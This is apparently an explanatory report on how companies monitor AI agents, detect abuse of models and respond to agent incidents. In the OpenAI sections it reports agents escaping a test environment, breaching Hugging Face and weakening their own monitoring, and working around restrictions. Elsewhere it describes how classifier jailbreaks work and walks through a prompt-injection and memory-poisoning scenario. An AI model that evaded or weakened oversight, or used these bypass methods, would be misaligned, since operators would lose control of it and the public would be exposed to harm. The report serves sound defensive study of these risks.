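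In general, the miss rate is

$$P(M)=P(R)\,P(M\mid R)+P(\text{not }R)\,P(M\mid \text{not }R)$$

where *M* means that the monitor missed a problem and *R* that an employee reported it. OpenAI's result concerns only the misses among reported problems, *P*(*M* | *R*). If employees report few problems, nearly all of the miss rate depends on the last term, about which the comparison provides no information.

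The number of reports also matters, because a monitor that missed a quarter of such cases would still have about a 6% chance of flagging all of them if there were only ten.

OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure the miss rate in real use. In a separate test, the monitor caught every attempt by agents to sabotage code changes, but OpenAI said the test was easier than real monitoring in several respects. A company can estimate the miss rate by planting known problems in realistic sessions or by having people thoroughly review a random sample of sessions the monitor did not flag.

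### OpenAI's changes after the summer of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's research agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, the incident began in internal security tests where OpenAI had not switched on its monitors for misaligned behaviour.

OpenAI then extended its monitoring to more of its training and testing. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published in October, describes a system with four layers:

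1. Small classifiers called activation probes look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity. OpenAI sets them to catch as much as possible, even at the cost of many false alarms.
2. A model reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use.
3. If that model finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened. It can read the full history and run code in an isolated environment.
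4. For sensitive work, an automated investigation compares the transcript with network logs and other records before it decides whether to alert a person.

The last layer can detect activity missing from the transcript, such as a network connection made by a program that keeps running in the background.

OpenAI also sends the second layer a random 5% of the traffic that the probes pass without raising an alarm, so it can estimate how many problems the probes miss. If the second layer found three real problems in this sample, the estimate would be about 60 in all the traffic the probes passed. The estimate leaves out problems that both layers miss.

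NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that internal traffic from Codex skips the probes and goes straight to the second layer. Reviews happen at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to make room for more. OpenAI is moving towards reviews at least every 30 minutes, which is much better than waiting until the session ends when an agent works for days.

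OpenAI tested the new system by replaying the recorded activity from the July incident. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. That was more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face in the original incident, which would have given people plenty of time to act. But OpenAI ran the replay itself and had designed the system after learning how the incident unfolded, so the result is weak evidence of how quickly the system would detect an unfamiliar attack.

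A real incident in September provides better evidence. A model in training reached the internet through a faulty network setting. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alarm three minutes later, while training was still under way. The system can therefore work quickly enough to be useful, though one success doesn't show how often it does.

In October, the AI evaluation group METR estimated how much of OpenAI's internal agent traffic was eligible for monitoring. The estimate was 99.2% for Codex and roughly 75% to 94% for other internal agents that used OpenAI's API and ran on models at least as strong as GPT-5.5 (Cross, 2026, *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI’s Agent Monitoring*). In March, OpenAI had said that its monitoring covered more than 99.9% of internal coding traffic. METR's Codex figure is only slightly lower, so the main gap was in the other agents.

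Gaps in coverage limit even a good monitor. If dangerous actions were spread evenly across monitored and unmonitored activity, a monitor that caught 83% of those it reviewed would catch 62% to 78% overall, based on METR's lower and upper estimates of coverage. It would catch a smaller share if dangerous actions were more common in unmonitored activity.

Agents can also reduce monitoring coverage themselves. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reports that two OpenAI agents did this in October during ordinary coding work. This is a reason to deny agents permission to change their own monitoring.

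### Google DeepMind's plan for its internal agents

Google DeepMind's AI Control Roadmap, published in June 2026, treats the company's own agents as possible insider threats, like employees who might use their access against their employer. Shah and Flynn explain that the company still trains its models to behave well, but designs its monitoring to work even if that training has failed. Agents receive more permissions as they show they can use them safely.

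The plan strengthens safeguards as models improve. Four detection levels, D1 to D4, depend on how well a model can evade monitoring, and three response levels, R1 to R3, depend on how much damage it could do. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind treats its own AI agents like rogue employees*, detection measures include reading the model's reasoning, checking its actions and inspecting its internal activity, while response measures range from delayed alerts to access controls and the ability to shut an agent down.

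This sequence addresses the problem Pachocki identified. A company that relies on a model's written reasoning needs another method ready before that reasoning becomes unreliable. It needs better detection if the model can hide its intentions but do little damage, and faster intervention if the model is easy to monitor but can quickly cause severe damage.

DeepMind tracks coverage (the share of traffic it monitors), recall (the share of misbehaviour it catches) and response time. It can calculate coverage and response time from its records, but not recall, because nobody knows how much misbehaviour went unnoticed. OpenAI's miss rate has the same problem. DeepMind's plan includes drills, which can help estimate recall because the organisers know what misbehaviour they planted.

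DeepMind's prototype monitor has analysed one million coding tasks. Most of the events it flagged arose because an agent misunderstood something or was too eager to reach the user's goal, not because it was acting as an adversary. OpenAI similarly reported that its agents worked around restrictions to complete their tasks and showed no sign of hidden aims. These findings suggest that companies should design their monitoring for overeager actions and mistakes first. They are weaker evidence that agents have no hidden aims, because monitoring would not flag an agent that successfully concealed them.

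DeepMind used the research to build a live monitor for Gemini Spark, one of Google's agents. The monitor can respond to problems such as accidental data deletion as they emerge. Shah and Flynn don't say how many of the million tasks were flagged or how many flags were correct. Other companies can use the plan as a design, but they can't judge from it how well the monitor works.

### Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions

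Anthropic used monitoring data to study whether less harm occurs when agents run in auto mode. It took Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database, and 10 meant irreversible harm across a company.

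Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of severity 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic found a gap at every severity level it tested. This measure is more relevant to a company than a count of blocked commands because it covers harmful actions in real work. But the comparison doesn't show that auto mode caused the difference.

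One problem is that both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. The table shows what this could mean for 100,000 sessions in each mode, using invented flag counts.

| | Manual approval | Auto mode, flagged equally often | Auto mode, flagged three times as often |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Share with serious harm | 6.3% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
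| Sessions with serious harm | 63 | 24 | 72 |

If auto mode sessions were flagged about 2.6 times as often, the two modes would have the same rate of serious harm per session. Auto mode sessions could be flagged more often if, for instance, they are longer and so more likely to contain something suspicious. Anthropic doesn't publish how often it flagged each kind of session. The calculation also leaves out harm in unflagged sessions.

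Users also chose their own mode, which could bias the comparison. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Gusto who switches out of auto mode when he works on live systems so he can check each tool call himself. Anthropic recommends similar caution. If many users do this, manual sessions will contain more opportunities for serious damage and could have a higher rate of harm even if manual review works better. The bias could also go the other way, because people may give auto mode longer and harder jobs.

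Even with manual approval, a person may not have reviewed the harmful action, because many users had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt. Part of the gap may therefore reflect actions that nobody reviewed rather than reviewers' mistakes.

Finally, the model that graded the sessions could have made errors. The rates of serious harm are so low that if the grader wrongly found it in 2% of harmless sessions, most of the auto mode cases would be false. Equal error rates in both groups would not create the gap, but the grader's error rates could differ if the transcripts revealed which mode the user chose. Anthropic doesn't say whether it hid this from the grader. It also gives no session counts, so the size of the sampling error is unknown.

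The result is consistent with auto mode reducing harm, as is the result of Anthropic's experiment with paid testers. Anthropic could measure the effect by randomly assigning similar jobs to each mode and comparing harm across all sessions, with people checking a sample of the grades.

### What monitoring costs

In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argue that storing and processing every model call, reasoning step and tool call would become impractical. They use the example of a bank whose agents verify new clients' identities, retrieve their credit histories and flag compliance risks. Network engineers solved a similar problem partly by recording a small sample of traffic, such as one packet in 1,000. Such a sample can show how agents normally behave but would miss a single leak 99.9% of the time.

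Srikumar and Nguyen therefore recommend monitoring high-stakes work more closely. An agent that checks loan applications needs detailed records, whereas one that summarises meeting notes may not. Enforced controls can also reduce the monitoring workload. In the earlier example from OpenAI, a sandbox handled about 93% of actions without review. If a company could safely exclude the same share from monitoring, the 4,000 false alarms in the million-action example would fall to about 290.

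Srikumar and Nguyen argue that sandboxes and limited permissions, which some people would rely on instead of monitoring, work only against failures that someone predicted. The split-token case supports their point, since the scanner blocked the expected form of the token and the agent found another.

Reviewing the logs also takes computing power. OpenAI estimated in August that its expanded system added roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it monitored. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI would not pass this cost on to customers, but a company that built its own monitor would have to pay it. A simple first check can reduce the cost. Anthropic cut the overhead of one set of classifiers from 23% to about 1% by running a simple check on everything and a more compute-intensive one only on suspicious cases. The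 saving depends on the first check, because the second examines only what the first one flags.

Checking every action before it runs slows the agent down, but reviewing actions afterward allows harm to occur first. In March 2026, an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it. Reviewing the agent's actions within 30 minutes might have shortened the exposure but would not have prevented it.

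Human reviewers may be the scarcest resource. Srikumar and Nguyen cite a burnout rate of 71% among staff in security operations centres, where analysts review alerts about possible attacks. Agents can make the work harder because a reviewer may need specialist knowledge. When an agent rejects a bank client, for example, someone has to decide whether the rejection was reasonable or discriminatory.

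Monitoring also affects employees' privacy, because the logs contain what they typed and the files their agents read. OpenAI says people see only the interactions its monitor flags. This limits the intrusion, but reviewers would still examine about 4,000 harmless actions and the conversations around them in the million-action example with a single check. A second automated review would reduce that to about 200, so fewer false alarms would protect privacy and save reviewers time. Srikumar and Nguyen want companies to decide what to record, who may read it and how long to keep it before they start logging.

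Several firms may each hold part of the record of an agent's actions. In the bank's case, the model provider might have the model's responses, a software vendor the tool calls, and the bank the resulting changes to its accounts. OpenAI can compare an agent's transcript with network logs because it holds both. The bank would have to get the missing records from its suppliers, and it usually couldn't run activation probes, because they need access to the model's internal activity. Srikumar and Nguyen propose a shared format that records which model an agent called, which tools it used and what data it accessed. That would make records easier to combine, but the bank would still need contracts requiring its suppliers to hand them over quickly enough for the bank to act on an alarm.

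## How model providers detect and stop abuse

A company that monitors its own agents mostly finds them making mistakes or doing more than they were asked. A model provider also has to find customers who deliberately misuse its models. It can compare activity across all its customers, but it often knows little about who they are.

In May 2026, a classifier at Anthropic blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research aimed to make the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, spread more easily and evade the immune system. The applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military institute. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers abuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes the investigation that followed. The investigation included most of the steps that lead from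 a written policy to a banned account.

### From written policy to banned account

A provider first needs rules that define abuse. Anthropic's usage policy forbids uses such as weapons development and non-consensual surveillance, and a separate policy limits the regions where people may use its models. The regional rules can be easier to apply. When two researchers used Claude to study and redesign toxins, work that could lead to medicines or weapons, Anthropic banned their accounts for breaking the regional rules.

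Classifiers then check requests and responses for forbidden content. In the chikungunya case, they blocked every exchange connected with the application. A block doesn't reveal who is behind a request or what else they are doing. Anthropic's staff still investigated because the combination of subject and institution worried them.

Investigators look for features that link accounts, such as shared network connections, software or distinctive instructions. In one case, they found a platform that gave dozens of life-science researchers access to Claude from countries where Anthropic offers no service. The platform sent its traffic through the United States and used a zero-data-retention service, under which the provider doesn't store the content of requests. In another case, about 70 news websites looked independent but shared one hosting setup, through which investigators traced them to a single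 account and a French advertising agency.

Anthropic banned the accounts linked to the chikungunya platform, worked with partners to take down its relay networks, and shared its findings with government authorities and the other AI companies affected. It also improves its detectors using what it learns from investigations. For example, it launched new classifiers for explosives and weapons development after several weapons cases.

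Model providers' own detectors miss some abuse, and some investigations start with a tip from outside the company. A tip from the research project All Eyes on Wagner led Anthropic to an account that produced Russian propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic. Another tip, from OpenAI, led Anthropic to a political campaign in Kenya that was disguising its posts as the views of ordinary citizens.

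### Checking requests and responses

Anthropic's best-documented detectors are its constitutional classifiers. Anthropic trains them to enforce a written set of rules, called a constitution, using examples generated from those rules. The published versions cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The first version of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers used one classifier for the user's request and another for the model's response. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that this version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 randomly chosen Claude.ai conversations. It also raised computing costs by 23.7%, according to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*.

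*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two ways around that version. An attacker could scatter pieces of a forbidden question through a computer program and ask the model to reassemble them, or have the model answer in code words, which looked harmless to a classifier that saw only the answer. Such tricks also made the model less capable. Two attacks of this general kind cut Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. Because the loss varies between attacks, an attacker could look for one that does less damage to the answers.

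The solution was to have one classifier read the request and response together. Cunningham and colleagues tested it with a red team, people who act as attackers. The testers looked for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past a model's safeguards on most forbidden questions in a field. An attack counted as a serious weakness if it got answers to more than five of eight target questions, with at least half as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

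| System | Attempts | Serious weaknesses | Weaknesses per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate checks on request and response | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| One check on the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| A cheap check on every exchange, then a stronger one on suspicious cases | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |

These counts are small. If the first two systems were equally weak and every attempt were independent, the second would still do this well by chance about 25% of the time. For the two newer systems together, the figure is about 8%. The attempts were not really independent, since testers learn from their failures. The researchers also changed the questions and rewards for the last system. The case for reading whole exchanges therefore depends as much on the known attacks it addresses as on these rates.

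### Reading the model's internal activity

The current version adds an activation probe, the kind of detector that OpenAI uses in its internal monitoring. Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes text, and because it computes them anyway, the probe costs very little to run. For each token, or short piece of text, the probe multiplies the activations by learned weights and adds up the results. During training, Cunningham and colleagues averaged this score over the last *M* tokens:

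$$\bar z_t=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1}\left(w^\top a_{t-k}+b\right)$$

Here $a_t$ is the list of activations at token *t*, and *w* and *b* are the probe's learned parameters. A high average across tokens suggests harmful content. Averaging prevents a whole conversation from being flagged because of one misleading token.

In the full system, the probe screens every exchange, and a larger classifier, combined with a probe, examines the suspicious ones. Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on real traffic without letting it block anything, and it flagged 0.05% of exchanges, or 500 per million, compared with about 3,800 extra refusals per million conversations for the first version. The full system needed about one-fortieth of the computing power of the single classifier that read whole exchanges.

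The 0.05% includes any correct flags, so the rate of false refusals is at most about that high. The main evidence on how many harmful requests get through, which the 0.05% doesn't measure, is more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming. Nobody in that time found a jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. Outside the paid programme, experts had found universal jailbreaks for the previous two-stage version, using automated tools and considerable effort. A determined attacker may therefore need more time than the red team had, but could still succeed.

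Google has a comparable system for cyberattacks, a harder subject because requests for help with them closely resemble legitimate security work and even ordinary programming. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes designed to detect these requests. Its results informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini.

Long requests were a particular problem because a few suspicious tokens hardly change an average over the whole text. In a 10,000-token program, for example, 20 suspicious tokens make up only 0.2% of the text. One of the new probes therefore uses the highest score of any token. Another averages the scores over stretches of ten tokens and uses the highest average, which gives some protection against both diluted signals and single misleading tokens.

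The probe classifies the clear cases itself and sends uncertain ones to a language model. When about 8% of cases were sent on, the combination made fewer errors than the language model alone, although the margin of error was wide. Kramár and colleagues also report that combining a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash can outperform Gemini alone at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost.

| | Anthropic | Google |
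|---|---|---|
| Subject | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Cyberattacks |
| What the detector reads | Request and response | Request |
| Computing cost | About 1/40 of an earlier classifier's | About 1/50 of a language model's |
| Resistance to attackers who adapt | No universal jailbreak found in 1,700 hours | Little reduction in successful attacks |

The two systems' results are not directly comparable because the cost figures have different baselines and the red teams attacked different defences. Kramár and colleagues also gave false alarms the most weight when they set their thresholds, which suits a product with many legitimate programmers but lets more attacks through. They tested the probes on types of data absent from the probes' training data, including long requests and existing jailbreaks. This reflects real use better than a test on familiar examples, because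 abusers have no reason to imitate the training data.

### Splitting a harmful project into harmless steps

Some abuse can't be recognised from any single exchange. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the attackers' software divided each intrusion into small jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to separate Claude agents. Each job looked legitimate by itself. The attackers also claimed to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences.

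The same method worked for an Iranian user who was developing malware across 16 accounts. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic found that its safeguards were less consistent when the user later split the work across smaller sessions. A Russian buyer of restricted goods needed only price quotes, supplier searches and tender documents, so no single message had to contain anything suspicious.

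A made-up example shows why a stricter check on each message won't solve this. Suppose a provider has 50 million accounts, and for each of four tasks, one account in 100 asks for help: scanning a network, testing login details, exporting a database and disguising a program. Blocking any one of these tasks would affect 500,000 accounts. If the tasks were unrelated, the provider would expect fewer than one account to request all four, so the combination is much more informative than any single request. But the tasks are related, because professional security testers do all of them, so the combination doesn't prove abuse.

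To detect such combinations, a provider has to keep records of earlier sessions and recognise when several accounts belong to the same person. Abusers try to prevent both. One producer of fake news in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts. The chikungunya platform used zero data retention, which companies may also want for confidential work. Because no content is stored, investigators have less to compare when a suspicious pattern appears later.

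The way an agent works can suggest abuse. At peak times, the espionage group's agents made thousands of requests, several per second, which no person could do by hand. But a legitimate coding agent can also work at that speed. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports that Anthropic is developing detectors for long chains of autonomous steps and for agents that choose their next target themselves. These detectors examine how the steps of an operation fit together, so they may catch attackers whose individual requests are ordinary.

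### Verified access for legitimate work

A security researcher and a criminal may send an identical request to find a flaw in a piece of software. The provider can tell them apart only by learning something about the sender, since anyone can claim to work for a security firm. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program is meant to let approved defenders continue work that the company restricts for other users. Guru and colleagues report that, on its most capable models, Anthropic blocks requests for clearly prohibited activities, such as developing ransomware, as they arrive, and directs riskier work that has legitimate uses to the program.

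When a provider verifies its users, attackers have to fake or steal whatever it checks. Anthropic reports that criminals have tried to reach restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted-access programmes. Even a real record of security work doesn't prove that a user is trustworthy. One extortionist claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to companies that the same person had broken into and extorted. A provider therefore still has to monitor verified users, though it can accept unusual requests from them more readily.

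Biology raises the same difficulty. The classifiers target help for novices with known biological weapons, so they largely allowed the toxin researchers' expert work on new compounds. They also allowed a user to have Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application on how viruses related to smallpox evade the immune system. The stated aim was to weaken the virus. Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't permit the beneficial uses of such work while blocking the harmful ones, and that providers should offer their most advanced biological capabilities only to trusted users. This may make access harder for legitimate researchers without a recognised institution.

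### The 832 banned accounts

Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They compared each account's activity with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and recorded 13,873 observations. Of these accounts, 560 (67.3%) used Claude to develop malware, and 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means spreading from one computer to others inside a network. Most of these users therefore wanted help preparing attacks, and fewer had an agent working inside a victim's systems.

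The researchers also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which is the sum of points for the threat the user poses, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. They added the points because multiplying them would give zero to someone who had built working malware but had no known victim. The score therefore measures how much concern a case deserves, not how likely an attack is to succeed.

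The share of accounts with medium or higher risk rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is helping attackers do more sophisticated work. They acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. It could in principle explain the whole increase, as the table shows with invented numbers for an unchanged population of abusers.

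| | First half | Second half |
|---|---:|---:|
| Low-risk abusers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Higher-risk abusers | 500 | 500 |
| Low-risk abusers caught | 200 (20%) | 200 (20%) |
| Higher-risk abusers caught | 100 (20%) | 255 (51%) |
| Higher-risk share of those caught | 33% | 56% |

Changes in detection alone could explain Anthropic's figures only if higher-risk users had become about two and a half times as likely to be caught, relative to low-risk users. That would be a large improvement in six months, so part of the rise may be real. The researchers also found more activity that follows a break-in, such as looking up accounts on a victim's network, but this finding comes from the same banned accounts, so the same changes in detection would affect it.

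The researchers also chose the 832 accounts from those Anthropic had banned for cyber abuse, selecting ones with enough detail to classify the methods. Someone who runs a long operation through an agent leaves more detail than someone who asks for a few lines of code, so the sample may overrepresent ambitious users. This bias could have grown as more people used agents. The study is good evidence of what some abusers do with Claude, but it can't be used to estimate how many there are.

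The paper found that the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign had the maximum risk score of 100 but used only 30 catalogued methods, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts and fewer than some low-risk ones. A detector that simply counted methods would therefore have ranked the group too low. The group stood out because its software let Claude carry out one step after another with little supervision.

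### What had happened before the bans

The red-team tests measure how often a classifier fails, but not how long an abuser can work before a provider notices. Case reports give some idea of this delay. The table combines the 2025 espionage campaign with six cases from Anthropic's September 2026 report.

| Operation | How it came to light | Known running time | What had already happened |
|---|---|---|---|
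| Chinese espionage campaign, 2025 | Sustained activity triggered detection | No start date given | About 30 targets and a handful of confirmed break-ins |
| Attacks on European political groups | Not stated | One month on stolen access keys | Access to at least 14 organisations and theft of 12 to 26 GB of data |
| Suspected members of the ShinyHunters extortion network | Not stated | About three weeks on one stolen key | Theft of more than a terabyte from one technology firm, among other break-ins |
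| Fake dating apps | Not stated | At least two weeks | AI personas had talked with at least 25,000 people |
| Weapons developers in Yemen | Internal investigation | Not stated | A guided rocket test, which apparently failed |
| Commercial surveillance of social media users in Iran and the Gulf | Not stated | Still a pilot | No evidence of the later stages being used on real targets |
| Surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service | Not stated | Not stated | A system covering about 25 million SIM cards, running without Claude |

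In several of these cases, serious harm came before the ban. Some attacks move too fast for any human investigation. One intruder took about three hours to get from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems. In the espionage case, Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it found them. Investigators need time to find the whole network, but every account they leave open in the meantime can do more damage. Blocking dangerous requests as they arrive could help, if the classifier recognises them.

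A ban also can't undo what an attacker has gained. Anthropic found signs that the espionage group had passed its access to other teams after the first break-ins. Those teams could continue without Claude, and the victims have to close the remaining access.

Propaganda can be easier to stop early, because a model provider may see the texts before anyone publishes them. The French advertising agency's network published at least 8,913 articles, but most of those Anthropic identified attracted little response from real readers. Anthropic says it stopped the operation before it could build an audience, but it also observes that influence operations often fail to reach a real audience, so this one might have failed anyway. The Russian propaganda in the Central African Republic had wider reach, because a radio station was already broadcasting it every day.

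Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases for its report, so they can't be used to calculate its average delay or success rate. Providers' reports would be more informative if they included the time from the first abusive request to the ban for every case found, including routine ones.

### What banned users do next

A ban prevents later harm only if the user stops or becomes less effective. If a share *c* of the harmful activity continues elsewhere, and is *e* times as effective as before, then

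$$\text{share of later harm prevented}=1-c\,e$$

If 80% of the activity continues after a ban and is three-quarters as effective as before, the ban prevents 40% of the harm. Nobody has measured either number across banned accounts, but Anthropic's cases include people who continued in three ways.

The simplest way around a ban is to open another account. The operator of the chikungunya platform regained access within days of the ban, and within weeks was developing the platform through subscriptions under new identities. Anthropic accuses the Chinese technology company Alibaba of using Claude's answers without permission to train its own models. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. OpenAI's tip about the Kenyan campaign also concerned a user who had returned to OpenAI's own platform.

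Others move to a different model. The chikungunya platform began sending biology questions to models with looser safeguards, and its developer wrote an automatic test to make sure that questions Claude would refuse never reached it. Anthropic says researchers at Zhipu, another Chinese AI company, gave up trying to extract cyber skills from its Fable model and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because they judged those models' safeguards weaker. How well strict safeguards protect the public therefore depends partly on what other available models will do.

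Some users no longer need a provider. The Malian system runs on local models, so the ban stopped Claude from helping to develop it further but did not stop the surveillance. The weapons developers in Yemen had already built simulation software that works offline. Openly available models make this easier because users can run them on their own computers, where no provider can block them.

Providers reply that bans and blocks still make abuse harder, and some evidence supports this. Alibaba had to maintain thousands of accounts with disguised network connections, disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards. In another case, a researcher planning risky experiments on bird flu could get help only from Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, because the classifiers on stronger models blocked the work. Anthropic estimates that these two models provided mainly clerical help with data analysis and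 study design. This is the clearest example in the report of a safeguard reducing the help an abuser received, though it relies on Anthropic's own estimate.

Bans on ordinary accounts could lead to more thefts from legitimate customers if they make stolen API keys more valuable. API keys are the codes that let a company's software use a model, and many criminals now use stolen ones. The company pays for the criminal's use, which appears in the provider's records as the company's own.

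The other reply is that investigations produce intelligence, which a provider can use to warn victims, share lists of malicious websites and addresses with other companies, and train its detectors on new methods. Microsoft published its own account of a Russian group's attacks on hotel guests in July 2026, and Anthropic found the same method in its investigation. Each company could see a part of the operation that the other might miss. When the chikungunya operator returned, Anthropic learned that the virus research had gone beyond a funding proposal. Such information can help even when a ban doesn't stop the person, but only if someone acts on it. To show that less harm followed, providers would have to report what victims and authorities did with their warnings.

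### What a company sees

A company that uses the model sees little of this process. Its staff may have a request refused or be asked to verify their identity, and the provider may contact the company if it finds that an attacker has broken in. The company can also compare published lists of malicious addresses with its own network records. It can't see the suspicious accounts the provider is still watching, or the patterns that connect them.

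The company can see one early sign of abuse itself, which is unusual use of its API keys. In the attacks on European political groups, the attacker's software rotated through stolen keys and mixed its requests with those of the rightful owners. A company that uses one key for everything would have trouble noticing this. Separate keys for each application make it easier to spot unusual use, such as a customer-service key suddenly being used for coding jobs at night, and to revoke one key without stopping all the company's agents. Anthropic advises companies to protect these keys as carefully as the credentials for their live systems.

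It also advises them to buy access only through authorised channels. One group advertised cheap access to Claude, sent customers' requests to a different model, and installed software that stole their login details. An employee trying to save money could have exposed the company this way without intending harm.

Misuse by the company's own staff is harder for the provider to recognise. Suppose a salesperson who is about to join a competitor asks an agent to export the customer list. This looks like a routine request to the provider, whose usage policy may not cover the company's internal rules. But the company knows the salesperson's role and whether they have handed in their notice. It can require approval for bulk exports and check whether each large export matches an assigned task.

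To trace misuse to an employee, a company needs logs that tie every session to a named person and that neither the person nor the agent can alter. A detector can then use the person's role as context, as Snowflake's does, so that it doesn't flag every authorised security test. Even a good match between a session and an employee doesn't prove that the employee was responsible, because someone may have stolen their login details. Before accusing anyone, the company should check which device started the session and whether the employee was using it. The logs won't show staff pasting company data into personal AI accounts, so the company has to look for that in its network records or on the devices it manages.

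## Responding to an incident that involves an AI agent

Suppose an online retailer's AI support agent reads a customer's email that contains hidden instructions. The agent follows them and starts copying customer records to an outside file-sharing service. A monitor raises an alarm at 10:20. What the company's staff do in the next hour will partly determine how much harm follows.

### Ordinary incident response

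NIST's 2012 guide to handling computer security incidents described a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and a review afterwards. The current edition, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), replaced that cycle with six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect are continuous work that prepares a company for incidents, while Detect, Respond and Recover deal with the incident itself. In 2012 most incidents were narrow in scope and took a day or two to resolve, but recovery now often takes weeks or months. Nelson and colleagues therefore advise companies to share lessons as they learn them instead of waiting for a final review.

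Containment means keeping an incident from spreading, for instance by blocking a file-sharing service. Eradication means removing whatever would let the incident start again, such as malware or a compromised account. Recovery means returning systems to normal operation.

Whether an agent's mistake counts as an incident depends on the definition. NIST's definition covers threats to information or systems "without lawful authority" and violations of security policy, and all the examples that Nelson and colleagues give involve an attacker. The invoice agent that renewed a subscription had valid credentials and no attacker behind it. OpenAI's broader definition for agents covers a failure or misuse that creates, or could plausibly create, an unauthorised effect. That includes the renewal, so a company using this definition would investigate the case rather than file it as a software bug.

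OpenAI divides the response into four stages: stop, contain, recover and learn. It bases an incident's severity on what changed, what is still active, and whether other deployments are exposed. If a network rule blocked the retailer's agent before any records left, the incident would have had no effect so far, but it could still be serious if a second agent reads the same inbox without such a rule.

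### Stopping an agent and revoking its access

This invented timeline for the retailer shows why responders have to end an agent's process and revoke its access separately.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | The harness obtains a token for the customer database, valid for one hour |
| 10:15 | The agent starts an export job at a reporting service and gives the service the token |
| 10:20 | The monitor raises an alarm |
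| 10:24 | A responder ends the agent's process, but the export continues |
| 10:40 | The responder finds the export job and revokes the token |
| 11:00 | The token would have expired |

The export ran for 16 minutes after the agent had stopped, and it could have run for 36 if nobody had found it. Revoking the token at 10:24 without ending the process would still have left the agent able to email records it had already read.

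Revocation may also take time to work. Some services check only a token's signature and expiry time, not whether the issuer has revoked it. If the database works this way, the retailer's token would work until 11:00 unless someone blocked it there. OpenAI warns that a credential broker, the service that issues tokens, can stop issuing new ones while old ones remain valid. A sensible order is to stop issuing new tokens, shut down the agent and its jobs, revoke the existing tokens, and then check the database's log to confirm that the requests have stopped.

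OpenAI recommends removing the narrowest risky capability. The retailer could turn off file sharing and let its agents keep answering customers. But responders can choose a narrow measure only if they know the cause. If they can't tell whether the instructions came from one email or from a compromised connector, a short, broad stop is safer. Nelson and colleagues suggest deciding in advance how long each measure should last, whether it is an emergency workaround that staff must remove within hours or a permanent fix.

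The agent must also be unable to interfere with the stop control. Ordinary software doesn't try to avoid being shut down, but agents have bypassed other restrictions, including their own monitoring. A stop command should therefore run under an account the agent can't use, on a machine it can't change.

### Sub-agents and poisoned memory

An agent may have delegated part of its work before anyone stops it. A sub-agent can keep running on another machine with its own credentials, and a scheduled job can start hours later. OpenAI advises responders to check that they have contained delegated work as well as the original task. Responders can do this quickly only if each sub-agent's records include the identifier of the task that created it. Otherwise they have to search for related activity by time, account and destination. Toyoda and colleagues found that gateways and harness permissions don't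 detect scheduled jobs, so responders also have to check the operating system.

Many agents keep notes between sessions, and an attacker can plant false information in those notes. Suppose the hidden email led the retailer's agent to save a note that an outside address belongs to the company's auditors. The note remains after the session ends, so the agent may send records to the same address next week without reading the email again. If several agents share these notes, they may all do the same.

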